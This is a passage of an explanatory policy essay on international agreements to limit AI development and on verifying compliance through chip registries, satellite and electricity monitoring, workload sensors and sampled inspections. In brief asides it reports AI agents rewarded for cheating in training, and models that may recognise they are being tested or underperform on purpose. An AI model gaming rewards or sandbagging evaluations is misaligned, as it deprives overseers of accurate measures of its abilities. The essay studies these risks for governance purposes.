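A warning channel can keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not make accidents rarer or slow a race. To do either, governments would have to limit AI itself. They could restrict how developers work, what people use AI for, how much compute goes into a model, how capable a model may become, or who may build one. The choice affects which countries have to join and which mistakes the agreement can prevent.

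### Six kinds of agreement

| Agreement | What it restricts | Who has to join | Error it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | How developers test, monitor and release models | Leading developers and their governments | Skipped tests and ignored warnings |
| Bans on particular uses | Applications such as AI control of nuclear launches | States able to use AI in that way | Giving a machine a decision that people should make |
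| Cap on training compute | The number of operations used to train a model | States with large data centres or chip factories | Building a dangerous model without realising it |
| Limit on capability | How well a model may score on an agreed measure | Leading developers, later their followers | Building models that people cannot monitor |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | All work that leads towards it | In the end, every country able to do the work | Overconfidence about controlling it |
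| Joint international project | Who may build the most advanced AI | The leading AI powers | Haste and misperception between rivals |

Shared standards are the easiest to accept because nobody has to stop development. The White House Accord of September 2026 is an example. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. OpenAI has asked for more. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory American rules and compatible international standards, including standards for when development should slow or stop.

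Bans on particular uses work best when the parties give up little by obeying them. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before such weapons had spread. Armies kept the lasers they use for aiming and measuring distance. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could succeed for the same reason. But no ban on particular uses would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test without anyone choosing it.

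A joint project goes furthest in removing rivalry. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international institution that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium everywhere else. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, was a similar arrangement for nuclear energy. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed. A country leading in AI would face the same argument about who gives up what first.

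### A call for prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

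The statement's brevity helps explain why people who agree on little else could sign it. It leaves open who would declare a scientific consensus, which country's public has to consent, and what developers must stop doing immediately. Scientific consensus is also hard to reach under a ban, because researchers would have to judge superintelligence by studying weaker systems. That may be possible, but the statement doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. A government could endorse it without changing anything, since no developer says it has superintelligence yet.

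### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried to turn such a prohibition into rules that inspectors could apply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

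The rule about chips supports the limits on training. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24, so the main prohibition would be hard to break with a small hidden cluster.

The limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American developers in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times as many as the draft allows. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm.

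The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could change the thresholds and admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years, so other countries would have to join too. Reluctant states would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure, and would face sanctions if that failed.

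The draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify. This prohibition is its weakest part, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, whereas training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. Yet the treaty probably needs the prohibition, because better algorithms gradually make any limit on compute ineffective.

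### How a compute cap loses force

Suppose governments cap training at 10^26 operations and training efficiency improves sixfold a year, roughly the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Training it in three months would require about 32,000 H100s today, but only about 900 two years later. A developer that used the full 10^26 operations at that point could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 today, without breaking the cap.

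The rate of algorithmic improvement is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says tenfold or more is possible, and that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in two years for what takes 10^26 today | Time for the operations needed to halve |
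|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.6 months |

A cap of 10^26 operations would already miss many of the models it was meant to limit. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, says that the count includes later training as well as the initial stage, and calls the news very bad for agreements based on compute. One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

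Legislators have so far used training compute figures as thresholds that trigger safety duties. Such a threshold is easier to lower than a cap, because a developer that crosses it may still train its model. California's frontier AI law uses 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic supported that figure as a starting point but has recommended 10^25 since June. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a test based only on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

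David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed figure. Anthropic's disclosure weakens the comparison, since some frontier models evidently needed less than a tenth of 10^27. The cost to small developers is still a fair concern, and a law could reduce it by exempting companies with little revenue.

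Governments could lower a cap on training compute on a fixed schedule. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall by about 14 per cent a month to keep pace. If governments assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true gain was sixfold, the cap would be four times too high after two years and eight times too high after three. A technical body could correct the schedule once or twice a year by training models with different amounts of compute and testing what they can do.

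Without limits on research or chips, a compute cap would gain only a few years, even if it were steadily lowered. After about three and a half years at the sixfold rate, the cap would be near 2 × 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s can perform in a year. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters costing half a million dollars. The cap would probably take longer to fall that low, because many of the known efficiency gains appear mainly in large training runs.

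### Limiting capability instead

A limit on what a model can do would still work as training became more efficient, provided that people could measure capability well. In November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

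Altman and Brockman would make the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair of the proposal as written, which would not stop anyone yet, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a rule that required proof of safety before each step could stop a developer for years.

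Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, based on the probabilities it gives to the words, or parts of words, that actually come next. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16, or about 5. This means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools.

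Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because their models divide text into different units. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 units and the other into 1,250. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of about 5.3, and a limit of 6 would treat them differently. Measuring predictions per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

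A more serious problem is how much capability perplexity leaves out. OpenAI's own figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including the models that learned to reason step by step. Perplexity has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would constrain developers more now. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.)

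Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, he estimated that capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a freeze on perplexity would at best make two years of progress take nearly four. It might slow progress less, because developers would shift their effort to whatever the limit didn't cover.

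In a reply on 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and if limited would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is especially worrying after July, because the limit could encourage the kind of training that had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating.

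A better limit would probably combine perplexity with tests of finished models, such as how much AI research they can do unaided. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, or a developer may hold back effort to get a low score. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capability, which avoids the need to measure capability at all. In its example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. The limit covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But if the company's total compute doubled every nine months, capability research would regain its original amount of compute after about 15 months, so the share would need regular revision too.

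### What governments have accepted

Governments have agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

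The Paris Call is an agreement on standards, and the companies' signatures have some value for that purpose because they include two leading American developers whose government stayed out. It could not become a compute cap or a moratorium without the United States and China. The two governments have their own dialogue, but it concerns warnings and guardrails and has set no limits on development.

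Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is short but plausible, since negotiators completed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in about nine months, although they were building on a 1985 framework convention. Guterres can bring in countries that would suffer from a catastrophe despite having no leading AI developers, but he cannot make the United States, which is wary of global governance, accept an oversight body.

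### Lessons from two treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while the other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also restrained countries.

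The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms have caused lasting resentment, because the five recognized nuclear states still have their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 under a clause that requires three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement that let today's leaders keep models that others could not build would invite the same complaint. A cap on new training would let followers catch up while leaders could not advance. This is fairer to the followers but harder for the United States to accept. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead.

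To address inequality between countries, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave poorer ones ten extra years to meet its limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were destroying ozone. In 1990 richer members also created a fund to pay for poorer countries' move away from CFCs, and China and India joined within two years. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives these restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's wide membership.

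Payments and penalties together can persuade a country to join an AI agreement when neither would alone. Suppose a country would lose 10 in growth by joining and gain 2 in safety. With a payment of 5, it would still be 3 better off staying out. If it would also lose 4 by being denied chips when it stayed out, it would be 1 better off joining. The United States and its allies control enough of the supply of advanced chips to impose that penalty, but China's effort to make its own chips will weaken it.

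The Montreal Protocol also shows how to revise a limit. Its members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs. After stronger evidence that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer, they agreed in 1990 to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer and most of the poorer members can tighten the limits for everyone, without each parliament having to ratify the change. By contrast, any amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers, and the treaty has never been amended. A compute cap that must fall every few months would need something closer to the Montreal rule, probably with the United States and China each able to veto larger changes.

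CFCs were easier to limit by international agreement than AI would be. A few companies made most of them, substitutes were being developed, and no government thought that making more would let it dominate the others. A state that expects military supremacy from AI would need a much larger payment, or a much greater fear of losing control, before it agreed to stop developing it.

### Objections to limits

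Delay means lost lives as well as lost money. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year without it means six million more deaths. A year's delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If the worst plausible catastrophe would kill ten million people, the delay would have to lower its chance by more than 60 points. Disagreement about a moratorium is therefore often disagreement about whether extinction is a serious possibility. The case for a moratorium also depends on whether each extra year still reduces the risk. MIRI's treaty might last for decades, and a government could reasonably support the first five years but not the twentieth.

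A limit may also help whoever ignores it, which is the main objection from those who favour racing. This objection is strongest against a ban by one country and weakest against an agreement that covers most of the chip supply. Even under such an agreement, a member could prepare in secret and then leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but that would be little protection if a member could start a prohibited training run on the day it withdrew. An AI treaty might therefore require members to put some chips under joint control.

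The bodies that enforce limits could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian control, though they think less than the present course does. A joint project carries more of this risk than their agreement, because a single institution would hold the most powerful technology and no competitor could check it. If three rival developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent. A joint project with the same 5 per cent chance is safer only if the added danger that someone seizes or abuses it is below about 9 percentage points. Compute caps concentrate less power than a joint project, since many companies can still build and sell models beneath them.

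Governments may also set a limit too early, which gives up benefits for little safety and may lose public support before the limit is needed. If they set it too late, the harm may be irreversible. Suppose experts think danger begins somewhere between 10^25 and 10^29 operations at today's efficiency, and is equally likely to begin in each tenfold range. A cap of 10^26 operations then has a 25 per cent chance of being too high. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the cap stays the same, that chance rises to 64 per cent in two years.

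A cap that stays at the same number allows more capable models every year, so deadlock favours faster development. Negotiators could reverse this by having the cap fall automatically unless the members vote to hold or raise it. States that wanted to move faster would then have to persuade the others. If the schedule proved too strict, the members could relax it once tests showed that larger models were safe.

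## Verifying an agreement and dealing with violations

A government will keep to a cap on training compute only while it believes its rival is doing the same. Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Each must declare all its AI chips and every site with more computing power than 16 H100s. The other may check the declarations, look for undeclared sites and find out what the declared chips are doing, without learning more of its rival's secrets than it needs.

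*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The study deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training split among many small sites. The effort needed has barely begun. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies in July 2026, stated that the world still lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

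### Two arms treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how much inspectors can do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles and where it kept them, and in the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites to count the missiles. After that, inspectors could choose a listed site and expect to reach it within nine hours. Other inspectors lived beside one missile factory in each country and checked what left through the gate. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

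The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the council voted down an investigation.

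AI chips are like missiles in that only a few factories can make them and inspectors can count them. But a missile of a banned type violated the INF Treaty wherever it was, whereas AI chips also have lawful uses, as did the equipment in the Soviet germ weapons programme. An AI agreement therefore needs inspectors to count chips, as they counted missiles under the INF Treaty, and some way to check how the chips are used.

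### Declaring chips and data centres

A government can start its declaration from sales records, because few companies supply advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at the chip factories could record the serial number of every new chip, and a registry could follow each chip until it was scrapped. The inspectors would need the same access to Chinese factories, which now supply much of China's own market.

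Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could identify the owners of 15.7 million of them but had traced only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Even after further tracing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to be missing from the records. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only about 1 per cent of those.

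### Checking the declarations

Inspectors can visit a declared site, count its chips and compare serial numbers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could use this method immediately if they had access to the sites. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator has moved 5 per cent of its declared chips elsewhere, an inspector who looks for 59 serial numbers chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

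Between visits, response times could help to verify where chips are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the time the chip takes to respond limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to a warehouse across town, so it is more useful against smuggling than against a government that hides chips on its own territory.

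### Finding undeclared sites

Suppose one side hides a site with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10^26 operations. The other side has that long to find the site. If it searches once a month and each search has a 20 per cent chance of success, nine searches have an 87 per cent chance of finding it.

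A site of this size would use at least 10 megawatts of electricity, and its cooling equipment would look odd on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most such sites. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a shipping container. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if their owners worked hard to disguise them. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), ordinary industrial buildings are the easiest place to hide a data centre. Hiding one on the sea floor is much harder, mainly because the hardware needs frequent repairs during large training runs.

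Algorithmic progress leaves inspectors less time to search. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, after one year the same hidden site could train an equally capable model in 48 days. Inspectors could fit only one monthly search into that time, and their chance of finding the site would fall from 87 to 20 per cent. Lowering the cap in step with efficiency would keep the run illegal but would not give inspectors more time.

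A developer can also split training among many small sites, each of which works on its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined whether American electricity data would reveal such sites. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. Such a load stands out if it has its own meter, because few businesses use power so steadily. In one set of measurements, only six of 796 larger buildings did. The Canadian utility BC Hydro had a similar problem with cannabis growers who stole electricity. It cut the theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing the power it supplied to each area with the power it billed.

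A small site that shares a meter with a large factory does not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips. Reaching 10^26 operations within two years would take about 130 such sites, if the chips ran about twice as fast as in the example above. About 2,650 random inspections a year would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is feasible, since the American workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. But a run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 hidden sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. Efficiency gains that reduced the computation needed would therefore give inspectors more work and less time to do it.

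These estimates suit a government that is enforcing the cap on its own companies. Parshall assumes that the meter readings are genuine and leaves out power generated off the grid, but a government that was cheating could falsify the readings or build its own generators. It would also be unlikely to admit thousands of foreign inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that by early 1963 the disagreement between Washington and Moscow over a ban on all nuclear tests had come down to the number of inspections allowed each year. The Soviet Union would accept three and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

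People may reveal violations that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These three need little new technology. If 50 people know about a hidden site and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest, as the long secrecy of the Soviet germ weapons programme suggests.

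### Establishing what declared chips are doing

An inspector can begin by adding up the work that a site reports and comparing the total with what its chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the seconds they were active. If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform about 5.2 × 10^25 in 30 days. If the operator can account for only 90 per cent of that, the remainder would add up to 10^26 operations in about 19 months, so a 10 per cent error in the accounts of one large site could conceal a breach.

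Companies could start reporting how they use compute before any treaty is in place. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that they regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

Inspectors must next confirm that each reported job is what the operator says it is. Yonadav Shavit set out an early method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then take snapshots from a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced them. Much of the later work develops this idea but has moved towards devices outside the chip, which operators could add to existing data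 centres.

One such device measures electric current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program learned the pattern of current when the chip was idle or answering requests, and raised an alarm at any other pattern. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Earlier programs had instead learned from examples of forbidden training, and one of them was right 98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests but caught only 43 per cent of training disguised in a way that was absent from its examples.

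Inspectors could not yet rely on Kimpson's method. The test used one chip and a tiny model, and nobody tried to adapt the disguise to the detector. The detector also has to learn from a recording made on the operator's own chips. If the operator slips some training into that recording, the detector may later miss training without any sign that it is failing. It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would have about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms from single chips and respond only when many chips raised one together, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks.

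Network taps would record the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such device, which was still a schematic design in June. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that reruns parts of a declared job and checks whether the results match. Rerunning provides persuasive evidence but takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 trusted chips would need 29 days to repeat 1 per cent of a run of 10^26 operations.

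Features inside the chip could give inspectors the clearest view. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets outsiders confirm what code ran without seeing the data. Harack and colleagues expect it would take several years to design new features and get enough of the new chips into data centres, while devices outside the chip might need only months of focused work. A government would also struggle to prove that a new feature had no secret second purpose, because fully inspecting an advanced chip destroys it. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around both kinds of method until researchers solve a long list of problems.

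### How many jobs to check

Inspectors cannot rerun every AI job, so they would check a random sample. If 1 per cent of a country's jobs break the rules and a check always recognises a breach, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300).

Small changes in the assumptions weaken this result a great deal:

| Change to the example | Chance that 300 checks find a breach |
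|---|---|
| No change | 95% |
| Each check misses half of the breaches it examines | 78% |
| Only 0.1% of jobs break the rules | 26% |
| One job in 10,000 breaks the rules | 3% |

The last row is the most realistic for a compute cap, because a single enormous job is enough to break the cap. Inspectors should therefore check randomly chosen chips at randomly chosen moments, rather than sample from the list of jobs. If the forbidden run takes up 10 per cent of all chip time, 29 such checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Inspectors would also have to find out whether one job continued another, because otherwise a developer could present a forbidden run as several permitted ones.

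Checks can also flag lawful activity as a violation. If each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful jobs, a country that obeys every rule still has a 95 per cent chance of at least one false accusation in 300 checks. Rechecking each flagged job by an unrelated method with the same error rate would cut the expected number of false accusations from three to 0.03. An accusation should therefore be supported by at least two unrelated methods before it goes to political leaders.

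Better sampling does not help with small models, which the cap allows. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors would have to monitor virtually every cluster that could run a model to be confident that nobody was using it for forbidden research.

### Protecting secrets

An inspector who could read everything on a chip could steal the AI model. Negotiators of the INF Treaty had a similar worry. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, then retreated when Soviet leaders seemed ready to agree, because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their plants. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, the two sides settled on an X-ray of part of each large sealed container, which was enough to tell a banned missile from a permitted one.

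For AI, Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together. While a job runs, the operator's equipment produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the code and data that reveals nothing about them. Later the operator loads the real files into the neutral data centre, which checks that they match the commitment, runs the agreed tests and releases only the result. For example, the inspectors might learn only that a run used 6 × 10^25 operations.

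Governments may hesitate to send their most valuable files to a shared building, even in encrypted form. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes a design that keeps confidential data at the monitored site and uses equipment that operators can add to existing data centres. The discovery in December of weaknesses in widely used cryptography makes keeping the data on site seem wise. However, guards and inspectors would have to protect checking equipment at every large site instead of one.

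Some of these methods are ready and others exist only on paper:

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Usable now | Chips already sold |
| Inspectors who count chips | Usable now, given access | Shows nothing about undeclared sites |
| Satellite images | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Electricity data | Utilities use similar methods against theft | The host government could falsify it |
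| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Location checks by signal delay | Feasible soon | Too coarse to identify a building |
| Current and power sensors | Laboratory tests | False alarms and disguised training |
| Network taps and rerunning | Designs and pilots | Cost, and little testing against cheats |
| Features inside chips | Available on some chips | Hard to prove free of hidden functions |
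| Neutral data centre | Proposal | Both governments must trust it |

In late 2026, the two governments could verify roughly how many chips each had and where the large sites were, but not what the chips were doing. They could still enforce a crude version of the cap by switching off chips and having inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Some researchers from the two countries are already working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) calls for joint research on methods that both sides could trust.

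### Responding to a suspected breach

Suppose satellite images show cooling equipment for about 12 megawatts on an undeclared warehouse. The other government asks for clarification, and the accused has five days to explain what the building is and send its electricity records. If the answer does not settle the matter, inspectors have the right to enter within another five days. Their findings go to a joint commission of technical experts and diplomats, which has 30 days to decide what happened. These deadlines are illustrative. In 40 days a site with 10,000 chips would complete about 14 per cent of a run of 10^26 operations, so there would probably still be time to stop it.

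A declared site with 100,000 chips could complete the whole run in 29 days. If the dispute concerns a site that large, the agreement should require the operator to pause the job until the commission has finished.

The right to demand a special inspection is of little use if states never use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory since 1997, but none ever has. AMC Insights (2026) suggests that states are reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful friend, and recommends that unusual readings from a monitoring network should trigger inspections automatically. An automatic trigger would also let a government accept an inspection without appearing to give in to a rival. But if the trigger were too sensitive, inspectors would spend their time on false alarms at sites such as aluminium smelters and cold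 stores.

A government can also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as itself a violation, and that other members could presume the government is hiding a worse one. Without such a rule, the accused government could keep arguing about access until the training was finished.

### Telling a mistake from cheating

Two nuclear cases show what to look for in a state's response to a possible violation. In 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. South Korea let inspectors in and corrected its declarations, and the inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but imposed no penalty. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but the agency's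 samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Korea's scientists had broken the rules, but the government's behaviour once the matter came up set the case apart. Inspectors can put rough numbers on such evidence. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is cheating, and then find that its declaration omits 3,000 chips listed in sales records. If they would expect a gap of that size from 20 per cent of honest governments and 60 per cent of cheats, the chance of cheating rises to 25 per cent. They then ask to see the missing chips. If 10 per cent of honest governments and 70 per cent of cheats would refuse, a refusal raises the chance to 70 per cent, while granting access lowers it to 10 per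 cent even before the inspectors look inside.

The pattern of errors can also help inspectors detect cheating, because honest clerks count too many chips about as often as too few. If ten sites made independent mistakes, the chance that all ten would undercount is about 1 in 1,000. One faulty spreadsheet could produce the same pattern, though, so inspectors should first ask how the sites prepared their figures. Other signs of cheating, such as altered logs, false company names on purchase orders or staff who give identical, rehearsed answers, are harder to explain as honest mistakes.

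Inspectors also need to know who was responsible for a violation. A company may hide a training run from its own government, and that government then has as much reason as anyone to stop it. A government that closes the site, prosecutes the managers and hands over the records is behaving as South Korea did.

### Penalties and withdrawal

Penalties should depend on both the harm and the evidence of intent. A draft scale might look like this:

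| Finding | Response |
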